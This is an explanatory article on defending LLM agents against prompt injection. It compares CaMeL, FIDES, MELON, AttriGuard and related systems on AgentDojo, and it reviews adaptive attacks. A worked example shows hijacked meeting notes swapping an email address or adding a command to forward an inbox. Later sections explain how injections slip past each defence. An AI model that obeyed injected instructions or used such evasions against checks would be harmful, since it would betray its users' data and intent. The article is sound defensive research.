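An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches the model that has the tools. Willison makes an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, since a category name can't contain a new instruction.

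The obvious alternative was to have the user approve every action, but Willison expected people to tire of the questions and click "OK" as fast as possible. He also called his own design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo the protection. It also treats everything in the user's message as trusted, including pasted text such as the postscript about social security numbers.

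In the errand for Bob, this design blocks the added command to forward the inbox. The privileged model plans from the request alone, and the quarantined model reads the notes. The command may well fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for forwarding the inbox.

The document still goes to the swapped address. The quarantined model extracts the attacker's address instead of Bob's, the controller stores it as $VAR3, and the privileged model has the controller send the document to $VAR3. The attacker could even leave Bob's real address in the notes and add an instruction for the quarantined model to return a different one. Isolation also removes a chance to catch the problem, because the privileged model receives only a variable name. A single model that read everything might have detected that the address belonged to another company. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with pointing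 out this flaw, which he had not noticed.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", in 2025. It keeps the two models and also records where every value came from. Ordinary code checks this record before each tool call. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe these as separate mechanisms, with the split between the models protecting the control flow and the record protecting the data flow.

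**The privileged model writes a program.** It sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan in a restricted version of Python. Most models already write Python well, and the restrictions rule out constructs such as open-ended loops. Because the model writes the code before any tool has run, it has to know in advance what each tool's results will look like, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and adjust. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a full specification of the results to every tool description, as CaMeL's designers had done. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 52 lines, with about five tool calls and four branches.

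A custom interpreter runs the program piece by piece, calls the tools, and records which earlier values went into each new value. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports that if the program fails to run, the privileged model gets up to ten rounds to repair it.

When the plan needs a value from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model like a function, giving it a question, the text and a required format, such as an email address. Even if the text contains instructions, the model returns only a value, which the program stores in a variable. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a smaller model can do it. Willison points out that this model could run on the user's own device, so the company providing the privileged model would never see the user's documents.

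**CaMeL attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value.** *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that one tag lists a value's sources and the other lists who may read it. Parts of a single result can have different tags. For example, a calendar event's permitted readers may be the user and the invitees, while its description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it.

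**Derived values inherit tags.** An address that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted note is untrusted, even if the address is valid. *PolicySniff* (2026) describes CaMeL's strict mode as also tracking control dependencies. In this mode, if the program sets a variable to "yes" or "no" depending on what a note contains, the variable inherits the note's tags, even though it contains no text from the note.

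**A policy decides on each tool call.** A policy is a short Python function that takes the call's arguments and their tags, and either permits the call or refuses it with a reason. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce one that allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source. Another might stop private data from being emailed to anyone who isn't permitted to read it. When a call breaks a policy, the system can ask the user to confirm the call.

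CaMeL never uses a model to check whether text looks suspicious. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the design treats the model as a black box, so it suits the many companies that use closed models and can't retrain them.

Independent tests support the basic claim. Xu and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack against 15 open models, 13 of them small. Attacks succeeded in 2,322 of 13,935 runs when the agents had no defence, and in 20 runs with CaMeL. Part of that difference comes from runs that ended without a usable program, which made up more than 15% of runs on eight of the models.

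### The errand for Bob as a program

For the errand, the privileged model might write something like this:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?",
                       notes, format=str)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?",
                          notes, format=EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address,
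           body="Here is the document you asked for.",
           attachment=document)
```

Suppose that the user shares the notes with Bob and a colleague, Carol, and that an attacker has got into Carol's account and can edit them. The user has already given Bob permission to read the document, but not Carol. A derived value has all the sources of the values behind it, and its permitted readers are the people who may read every one of them. The tags are then as follows:

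| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file | User, Bob, Carol |
| `name` | Notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| `address` | Notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| `document` | Shared drive; notes file, which supplied the name | User, Bob |
| Text of the email | User's request, through the privileged model | Anyone |

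The policy for sending email could have two ways to say yes:

```python
def send_email_policy(recipient, body, attachment):
    if is_trusted(recipient):
        return Allowed()
    if recipient in readers(body) and recipient in readers(attachment):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The recipient may not read this material.")
```

The first test passes if the user supplied the address. In this errand it always fails, because the address came from a file that other people can edit. The second test looks up the address in the lists of permitted readers, which identify people by their email addresses. What happens next depends on what the attacker changed:

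| Run | What reaches the send step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Bob's address and the right document | Allowed |
| Added command | The same, since the program has no step that forwards the inbox | Allowed |
| Swapped address | An outside address and the right document | Denied, or the user decides |
| Swapped name, private file | Bob's address and a file only the user may read | Denied, or the user decides |
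| Swapped name, shared file | Bob's address and another file Bob may read | Allowed |

CaMeL stops the attack that swaps the address, which the two-model design let through. The last attack still gets the wrong file sent to Bob, but nobody sees anything they weren't already allowed to see.

The policy can distinguish the swapped address from Bob's real one only if the user has already shared the document with Bob. If only the user may read it, both addresses fail the second test and the user has to decide in each case. The confirmation message can show the address, but the user has to recognise it. A list of known contacts would help by giving the policy a second source to check the address against. Without one, the notes are the only evidence of which address is Bob's. CaMeL can establish that the address came from somewhere an attacker might have written, but tracking can't establish whether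 the notes are correct.

Xu and colleagues build a stricter rule into CapLite, their own defence. The user must confirm any value that determines whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount of money, unless it appears in the user's request. That rule would interrupt the errand for Bob every time, even without an attack. In CaMeL, whoever writes the policy decides whether to impose such a rule.

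### Older ideas behind the design

Willison sees CaMeL's reliance on established ideas from security engineering as a strength. One of these ideas is control-flow integrity. Attackers used to take over programs by feeding them data that the processor ran as code. Operating systems responded by marking areas of memory as writable or executable, but never both. Attackers then found ways to redirect programs into code already in memory. Control-flow integrity limits this by confining a program to paths that a policy set in advance.

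Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt their definition from a 2005 paper by Abadi and others. An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Tool results may determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but they cannot add a branch. The program for Bob has no branches, so the notes cannot affect which tools run or in what order. By this definition, CaMeL provides control-flow integrity even without policies. The policies are meant to stop attacks like the swapped address, which change a value in the plan but not its steps.

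The tags come from information-flow control, which dates to Dorothy Denning's work in the 1970s. It attaches labels to data, passes them on to any values a program computes from that data, and restricts where labelled data may go. Taint tracking, a simpler, related technique, has long helped prevent SQL injection by marking the characters that came from a website's visitor.

The word "capability" comes from operating-systems research, where it usually means a token that gives its holder a particular right, such as permission to read one file. CaMeL's capabilities are closer to the labels used in information-flow control. They record where a value came from and who may read it, and the program may then use the value only as a policy allows.

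### FIDES

Information-flow control doesn't require a complete program at the start. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft whose planner chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Each piece of data has a label with two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. When two pieces of data combine, so do their labels:

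(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂), where i is T if both i₁ and i₂ are T, and U otherwise.

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. A label can also list the people who might have written something, and that list grows when you combine data. If the same two groups were the possible writers of the two documents, the label on the combined text would list all four people, because any of them could have contributed to it.

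Such tracking is difficult with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the input. Without a further precaution, one untrusted email in the conversation would make every later action untrusted, and the agent could do very little.

FIDES hides data selectively. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares its label with the label of the conversation so far. Anything that would make the conversation less trusted goes into a variable, and the planner receives only the variable's name. With a list of emails, the planner might receive the dates but not the subject lines or the text. Willison's design hides more, since the only results its privileged model receives are checked answers such as category names. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*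 (2026), both CaMeL and FIDES can control the flow of information more flexibly because they keep untrusted data out of the planner's input.

The planner can also ask an isolated model questions about a hidden variable. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner asks the isolated model whether there is a request, requires a yes-or-no answer, and reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the isolated model extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could cause a false "yes", but one bit is too little to carry an instruction. FIDES can record an answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source and still reject free text.

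Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- For an action with consequences, the decision to call the tool and all of the call's arguments must be trusted.
- For an action that sends information out, everyone who would receive the information must be permitted to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, then R ⊆ S.

In the errand for Bob, the first policy blocks both the real address and the false one, because both come from the notes. The second policy, used alone, gives the same result as the reader test in the CaMeL example. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments. For example, they can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

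Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack that names the agent's tools. After removing cases that the benchmark misjudged, they counted 152 successful injections against the undefended agent. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21. Those attacks succeeded because the planner can open a variable and read the text inside, and without policies nothing then limits its actions. With the policies on, no attack succeeded. No attack succeeded against a simpler planner that could never open its variables either, even without policies, but there were many tasks it couldn't do.

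The zero depends partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company deploying FIDES would have no list of attacks to work from, so it would have to work out which fields an outsider could write to.

Costa and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by whether a fixed plan could complete them. In a data-independent task, the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains, although the agent may still need a model to summarise or extract information. The errand for Bob is data-independent. In a data-dependent task, the right actions depend on what the agent reads. About 95% of the Workspace tasks and 90% of the Travel tasks are data-independent, but only 56% of the Banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks are. Many of the Banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions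 in it. FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions by design, because the instructions might come from an attacker.

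## The case for checking whether actions depend on the user's request

Plan isolation and label tracking both restrict what an agent may do once it has read untrusted text. MELON (masked re-execution and tool comparison) lets the agent read anything and change its plan as it goes. It intervenes only when the agent proposes a tool call very similar to one the same model would have proposed without seeing the user's request.

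Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed the *MELON* check so that developers can add it to an existing agent without retraining the model, labelling data or writing policies. It also works with closed models accessed through an API. MELON doesn't need to recognise malicious text, which helps because an injected order to send an email can have the same wording as a legitimate one.

### Actions that don't need the request

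Let T be the user's task, A₁…ₜ the agent's actions up to step t, and O₁…ₜ the tool results it has received. O′ stands for results that contain an injection. When an attack succeeds, Zhu and colleagues observe that

P(Aₜ₊₁ | T, A₁…ₜ, O′₁…ₜ) ≈ P(Aₜ₊₁ | O′₁…ₜ).

In other words, the agent's next action is about as likely whether or not the model sees the user's task and its own earlier actions. In a run without a successful attack,

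P(Aₜ₊₁ | T, A₁…ₜ, O₁…ₜ) ≫ P(Aₜ₊₁ | O₁…ₜ).

In the errand for Bob, the agent reads the meeting notes and then fetches a document because the user asked for it. A model given only the notes would be unlikely to fetch anything.

Both relations are unproven descriptions of how agents usually behave. MELON generates one action with the user's request and one without it, and compares the two; Zhu and colleagues don't estimate the probabilities.

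### The algorithm

After each tool result, MELON goes through these steps:

1. It joins all the tool results so far into one block of text.
2. It removes the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, and adds a neutral prompt. This prompt tells the model to summarise the text, and to carry out any instructions it contains before doing so.
3. It gives this input to the same model. This is the masked run. MELON stores any tool calls that the masked run proposes in a cache, but never executes them.
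4. The original run, which has the real request, proposes its next tool calls.
5. MELON writes each call as a short line of text and converts the line into an embedding. It then computes the similarity between every new call c and every cached call h, where φ is the embedding: sim(c, h) = φ(c)·φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|).
6. If any pair scores above 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the call runs. Otherwise the application runs the call, and the agent continues.

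The neutral prompt tells the model to summarise the untrusted text and obey any instructions in it. Summarising needs no tools, so if the masked run proposes a tool call, the call almost certainly came from the text. The prompt therefore exposes injections in a run that can't do any harm.

MELON compares tool calls using embeddings because exact matching would fail to match two emails to the same attacker with different subject lines. It compares only the recipients for emails, only the recipient and the amount for payments, and all the arguments for every other tool.

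### The errand for Bob with MELON

Suppose that the notes contain only the document's name and Bob's address. The masked run summarises them and proposes no calls, so the cache stays empty and nothing can match. If an attacker adds a line telling the agent to forward the inbox, the masked run proposes to do so. The original run might fetch Bob's document before it gets to the attacker's task, as in this example:

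| Run | Latest tool result | Original run proposes | Masked run proposes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Notes | Fetch document | Nothing | Continue |
| No attack | Document | Send it to Bob | Nothing | Continue |
| Added command | Notes | Fetch document | Forward inbox to attacker | Continue, and store the masked call |
| Added command | Document | Forward inbox to attacker | Nothing new | Stop, because the call matches the cache |

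The inbox is safe, but Bob doesn't get his document, because MELON ends the whole task when it finds a match.

MELON misses the swapped address because the false notes contain no instruction for the masked run to carry out, so the cache is empty when the agent emails the document to the attacker. If the attacker had written "send the document to this address instead", MELON might have caught the attack, because the masked run could then have proposed the same email.

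### Three refinements

A simpler version of the check would delete the request, run the model again and compare the two actions at that step. Zhu and colleagues found three problems with this version and tested their fix for each by removing that fix from the full system. They ran the tests on GPT-4o with an attack called Important Messages, which poses as an urgent note from the user and gives the user's name.

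| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MELON | 68.04% | 32.91% | 0.95% |
| Request deleted, with no neutral prompt | 69.07% | 32.43% | 2.70% |
| No cache | 67.01% | 29.41% | 1.75% |
| Text and tool calls compared together | 78.35% | 39.27% | 17.33% |

The neutral prompt gives the model a task. Without it, the model tends to treat the tool results as examples to continue and invents plausible calls. An invented call may differ from the attacker's, which hides the attack. It may also happen to match the user's, which causes a false alarm.

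The masked run has no user task to finish, so it often starts on the attacker's task before the original run does. The cache accounts for this difference in timing. Comparing only the current step of each run would miss the attack in the table above.

The third fix is to compare only tool calls, because two runs can make the same call while writing very different text around it. It prevents far more attacks than the other two fixes. Successful attacks rose from 6 to 109 out of 629 when MELON compared the text as well, but only to 17 without the neutral prompt and 11 without the cache. The version that compared text also had higher benign utility, probably because it found fewer matches and so interrupted fewer harmless tasks.

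The exact choice of neutral prompt and threshold matters less. Neutral prompts about grammar, translation or sentiment gave attack success rates between 0.95% and 1.43%, and thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 gave rates between 0.95% and 1.11%. The setup example in ucsb-mlsec's *MELON*, the official code repository, uses a threshold of 0.1, well below that range, so anyone repeating the experiments should check the setting.

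### Results on AgentDojo

The main experiment ran four attacks on all 629 cases in the original AgentDojo. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the attack figures averaged over the four attacks:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.41% | 69.08% | 16.06% |
| Repeating the user's request | 83.51% | 77.86% | 9.18% |
| GPT-4o as an injection detector | 81.44% | 20.83% | 1.27% |
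| MELON | 68.04% | 58.78% | 0.24% |
| MELON-Aug | 76.29% | 68.72% | 0.32% |

The average success rate without a defence combines very different results. Important Messages succeeded 51.03% of the time, while none of the other three attacks exceeded 6%. With MELON, those three never succeeded, and Important Messages succeeded 0.95% of the time.

The detector stops the agent whenever it finds an injection in a tool result, even one that the agent would have ignored, so few users get their tasks done. Waiting until the agent acts avoids these unnecessary stops. MELON lets failed injections pass, which is why it doesn't raise an alarm merely because the masked run proposed a call.

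MELON still noticeably reduces the number of user tasks an agent completes. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 66 of the 97 user tasks with MELON, compared with 78 without it. Under the Important Messages attack, utility fell from 54.05% to 32.91%, mostly because MELON also ends the user's task when it detects an attack.

MELON-Aug recovers much of this loss by also repeating the user's request after every tool result. The reminder keeps the original run on the user's task, so that run follows fewer injected instructions and MELON stops the agent less often. With GPT-4o under the Important Messages attack, utility rose from 32.91% to 52.46%, while successful attacks rose from six to eight. That looks like a clear improvement, but with OpenAI's o3-mini, average utility under attack rose by only one point.

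MELON also worked well with the other two models in the original tests, cutting average attack success from 15.78% to 0.95% for o3-mini and from 28.50% to 1.27% for Llama 3.3 70B. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a slightly different set of attacks and cases, and found a similar drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 16.89% to 0.26%. With Llama 3.3 70B, however, the rate fell only from 15.48% to 10.46%. MELON's protection may therefore depend more on the model and the setup than the original results suggest.

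The masked run doubles the number of model calls, so Zhu and colleagues put the API cost at about twice that of an undefended agent. The two runs can happen in parallel, which limits the delay. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly lower overhead, at 1.66 to 1.73 times the tokens, on three benchmarks covering personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. Benign utility fell by 7.5 to 17.4 points, and attacks that a language model had refined against the agent still succeeded 26 to 35% of the time.

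### Users who tell the agent to follow a document

MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of GPT-4o's attack-free tasks, or nine out of 97. In every case the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. One user asked it to pay the bill in a text file, which listed a car rental for 98.70 and included instructions to transfer the money to a given account. In the original run, the agent proposed the payment because the user wanted the bill paid. In the masked run, it proposed the same payment because of the instructions in the file. The calls matched, so MELON stopped the agent.

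A user may ask an agent to pay a bill when the bill alone is enough to produce the same payment call. The request justifies the payment, but the call doesn't depend on the request, as it usually does in harmless runs. Changing the similarity threshold wouldn't help, because the calls made with and without the request can be identical.

Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not errors, because the user is letting unverified text direct the agent. They have a point, since an attacker who changed the account number on the bill would also produce a matching pair. But the alarm can't distinguish the honest bill from the altered one. Under *MetaPI*'s rule for what counts as an injection, a biller who sets the amount owed is acting within their authority. Paying bills is an ordinary job for a banking agent. Asking the user to confirm the account would be more useful than ending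 the task.

FIDES blocks many of the same Banking tasks, although it works quite differently. MELON could also block the errand for Bob. If the notes say "email the budget to Bob", the masked run may propose an email to Bob. Because MELON compares only the recipients of emails, it would then stop the agent from sending the document, even though nobody had attacked the agent.

GPT-4o completed 12 fewer tasks with MELON, and at least three of those losses had a cause other than false alarms. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports false-positive rates from 0% to 15% across the four suites in a separate test. How often MELON interrupts people in practice will depend heavily on how often they ask an agent to act on a document.

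### Attacks that leave no matching call

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 cases in which Important Messages got past MELON, across all three models. They found four causes:

- **Attacks through text (48 cases, 72.73%).** The attacker's goal needed no tool call. The agent might, for example, recommend an expensive purchase in its answer to the user.
- **Repeated work (10 cases, 15.15%).** The tool results already contained part of what the attacker's task required. The original run used that information, while the masked run called the tools again to get it, so the calls didn't match.
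- **Invented information (4 cases, 6.06%).** The original run made up an answer instead of looking it up. When an injection asked for the user's phone model, for instance, the agent replied "iPhone X" without calling a tool.
- **Invented tools (4 cases, 6.06%).** The agent called a function that didn't exist, and the masked run didn't make the same mistake.

The published attack success rates work out to only 22 successes for this attack across the three models, so the 66 cases probably include attacks that passed the check without completing every step of the attacker's goal.

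Most of the misses come from comparing only tool calls. The version that also compared text let far more attacks through, so adding text isn't an easy fix. Developers worried about misleading answers need another defence against them.

### What the proof covers

Zhu and colleagues call MELON a "provable defense" in the title of the published paper. The proof applies to an extended version of MELON with n different neutral prompts, each giving a similarity score Xᵢ between 0 and 1. The system raises an alarm if the average score X̄ exceeds a threshold θ.

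Suppose that the expected score for a particular attack is μ, and that μ is above θ. The system misses the attack only if the average falls short of μ by at least t = μ − θ. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its mean, gives

P(μ − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt) × E[e^(s(μ − X₁))] × … × E[e^(s(μ − Xₙ))].

Splitting the expectation into separate factors like this requires the scores to be independent. Because each score lies between 0 and 1, a result called Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to e^(s²/8). The whole bound is then e^(−snt + ns²/8), which is smallest when s = 4t:

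P(missed attack) ≤ e^(−2n(μ − θ)²).

By the same reasoning, a harmless action whose expected score μ is below the threshold θ has a probability of at most e^(−2n(θ − μ)²) of raising a false alarm. Both error probabilities shrink exponentially as n grows.

The paper's example uses 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.5 and an expected score of 0.7 for attacks, which gives a bound of e^(−8), or about 3.4 in 10,000. The paper incorrectly gives 1.8 in 10,000. The error is small, but the bound depends on two conditions that are harder to meet.

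One assumption is that the scores are independent. They all come from the same model processing the same text, so an injection that goes undetected under a summarising prompt may well go undetected under a translation prompt too. If the scores always rose and fell together, 100 prompts would provide no more information than one. Drawing the prompts at random from a large pool would help, provided that μ is then the average score over that pool for the given attack.

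The other condition is that μ exceeds θ for every attack the system faces. A high benchmark average doesn't guarantee this, because some attacks can score far below the average. If an attack's expected score is 0.3, the same inequality shows that a check using 100 prompts would detect it at most 3.4 times in 10,000, and adding prompts makes a miss more likely. An attacker can aim for such a score, for example by writing an injection that takes effect only when the user's request is present.

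The main results use only one neutral prompt, so they don't test this version. With n = 1 and the same gap of 0.2, the upper bound on missed attacks is 92%, which guarantees almost nothing. Using 100 prompts would require 100 masked runs at every step. The low attack success rates are therefore experimental findings that the proof does little to support.

### AttriGuard

AttriGuard reverses MELON's test. MELON hides the user's request and looks for calls that remain, while AttriGuard keeps the request, weakens the retrieved text and looks for calls that disappear. He and colleagues define the control effect of tool results on a call c as

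CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c).

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the real tool results, and p⁰(c) is the probability after reading results that contain the same facts but no longer steer the model. A large difference suggests that the steering text in the tool results is causing the call. These probabilities aren't available for closed models, so AttriGuard runs the agent a second time on rewritten results and checks whether it proposes the call again.

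Another language model does the rewriting. It turns code-like structures into prose, so a payment record becomes a sentence stating the amount and the recipient. It also turns commands into descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text says the report should be sent." A stricter setting also removes reasons and prerequisites, such as a claim that the agent must make a payment before it can continue. The second run receives the original run's earlier actions, which stops the two from diverging during a long task.

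If the second run produces an identical call, AttriGuard lets the original call through. If it uses the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it doesn't use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns an empty result with a warning. The agent can then carry on with the user's task, whereas MELON would have ended the task.

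Rewriting the text can remove details that the task needs. Running the agent on the rewritten text alone would be simpler, but in a test with GPT-4.1 mini it cut benign utility from 70.59% to 61.76%. Rewriting only the code-like structures raised the attack success rate from zero to 12.17%, so much of the protection comes from turning commands into reports.

With the default settings, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo against Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B across four fixed attack templates. Benign utility rose from 57.61% to 67.39% for Gemini and fell from 59.78% to 54.35% for Llama. He and colleagues had removed attacks that work only through text, and tasks in which the user lets an outside document fully control an action. These two kinds of case cause most of MELON's errors. The paper tested MELON on the same reduced set, so the comparison is fair, but the zero attack success rate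 doesn't apply when a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that strangers can edit.

AttriGuard is also slower. With it, the average task took 32 seconds with Gemini and 41 with Llama, compared with 17 and 29 for MELON and 11 and 14 without a defence.

In a harder test on 61 cases, the attacker knew how the defence worked and had 200 attempts at each case. Attacks succeeded in 6.56% of cases against AttriGuard with Gemini, compared with 81.97% against MELON. All the successful attacks against AttriGuard made the agent visit a certain website. The attacker needed only to mention that more information was available there, and the agent treated the visit as a sensible part of its task.

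The swapped address should get past AttriGuard for a similar reason. The rewriting is meant to preserve facts, including the attacker's address, so the second run would propose the same email.

### Influence and permission

Two other 2026 systems develop the idea further. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for attacks that build up over several steps. After each tool result, it replays the pending decision with different versions of the request and the retrieved text, and tracks how the results change over time. If the retrieved text seems to be driving the action, the system removes the instructions from it, revises the action and continues. The researchers recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo with three models, and average utility under attack was 76.10%. False-positive rates ranged from 2.06% to 5.15%.

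Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, reduce the cost by checking only actions that can do harm, such as sending or writing something. For a proposed action Y and an input C, they measure the influence of each part X of the input by leaving it out:

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

A smaller model estimates these values. If a piece of retrieved text has more influence than the user's request, another model cleans that text. The system also deletes the agent's later reasoning and has the agent decide again. In a retail test where the attacker tailored its injections to the conversation, this cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%. Benign utility fell by less than three points.

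CausalArmor also has a conditional guarantee. Over N steps with M possible malicious actions, the probability of a successful attack is at most N × M × e^(−(β + γ)). β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action without the untrusted text, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours that action over a malicious one. Assuming that γ is positive means assuming that the cleaning works. For ten steps and five malicious actions, the bound falls below 1% only if β + γ exceeds about 8.5. Kim and colleagues offer indirect evidence for the assumptions about β and γ but don't measure γ directly.

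A deeper objection to all these systems is that an authorised action may have to depend on a tool result. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up. The tool result then influences the payment, but only the user has decided who gets the money. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) constructed 24 such cases. In each, they kept the authorised action the same and moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result.

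They scored the cases with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, using two different models. The harmless move made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models. On average, it changed the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did. The measure was still informative, since unauthorised actions looked more like attacks overall. But a threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

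AttriGuard also had trouble with these cases. In 240 trials of each type, it blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its language-model judge blocked a larger share of the unauthorised actions it reviewed, but 57.5% of unauthorised actions passed without reaching the judge because the second run had proposed an identical call, compared with 29.2% of authorised actions.

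The researchers had chosen the unauthorised actions themselves, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would propose them. AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents run freely on 14 natural tasks with conflicting text in the tool results. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 2 of 70 runs with the defence and 17 of 70 without it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases. AttriGuard also blocked an authorised action nine times, and in those cases the user never got the result.

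## Whether training and detection hold against attackers who adapt

In many of the tests described so far, trained models and checks such as MELON brought the attack success rate close to zero. People who build these systems disagree about how much protection this shows, because trained models and detectors still make mistakes, and an attacker can keep trying until one does.

### One failure in a hundred

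Willison calls 99% a failing grade for a defence against prompt injection. He argues that if developers had defended against SQL injection, an older attack on websites, with methods that failed 1% of the time, attackers would have broken into their systems almost at once.

The opposing argument is that a defence can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, on the launch of the company's Atlas browser. Stuckey accepts that prompt injection is unsolved and describes overlapping measures, including training, detectors and a rapid-response system that identifies and blocks new attack campaigns. Each measure stops some attacks and forces attackers to put more resources into the others. Willison likes the rapid-response system because OpenAI can watch for new attacks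 across all its users, but he worries that talk of "defence in depth" gives people a false sense of security.

Suppose that a defence fails 1% of the time and that every attempt is independent of the others. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a defence misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has over a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The same arithmetic can also support layering defences. If a second defence independently missed 1% of the attacks that got past the first, only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed, and 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 1% chance.

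Real attempts aren't independent. Some tasks are easy to attack and others resist nearly everything, so repeating an attack on a resistant task may achieve little. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which show attacks succeeding 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99%. But an attacker can also learn from failures, which makes later attempts better. Layers aren't independent either. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and both are language models, text that fools one may well fool the other, so the combined failure rate may be much closer to 1% than to one in 10,000.

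The risk and reach of each attempt also matter. Someone attacking one particular person by email can't send 100 strange messages without risking discovery. But a single injection planted on a popular web page may reach thousands of agents, and compromising 1% of them could be enough.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

A fixed set of attacks tests a defence only against text its developers could have studied beforehand, so the defence may have learned to recognise the wording of those attacks and not their purpose. In most of machine learning, a system that fits known examples too closely is still useful on similar ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that security is different because the attacker chooses the next example and has good reason to choose an unfamiliar one.

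*AutoDojo* measures how much more often injections succeed when the attacker can revise them. The attacker doesn't know which defence it faces and has six rounds to revise an injection. After each round, it learns only how many times the injection worked. One defence, PIGuard, is a classifier that looks for injected instructions so that the application can delete them from tool results. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the benchmark's standard attack never succeeded against PIGuard, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean the text, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

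A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. The standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence added to it would have looked effective.

Attack success also depends on the user's request. Against PIGuard, the revised attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to a document. In the second case, an attack can look like the ordinary instructions the user asked the agent to follow. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 attack cases, but it is consistent with MELON's difficulty with the same kind of request.

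### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the best-known test of this kind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Ten of these are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. For each defence, the team chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and gave it ample computing power.

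| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model | StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 100%, 96% and 100% |
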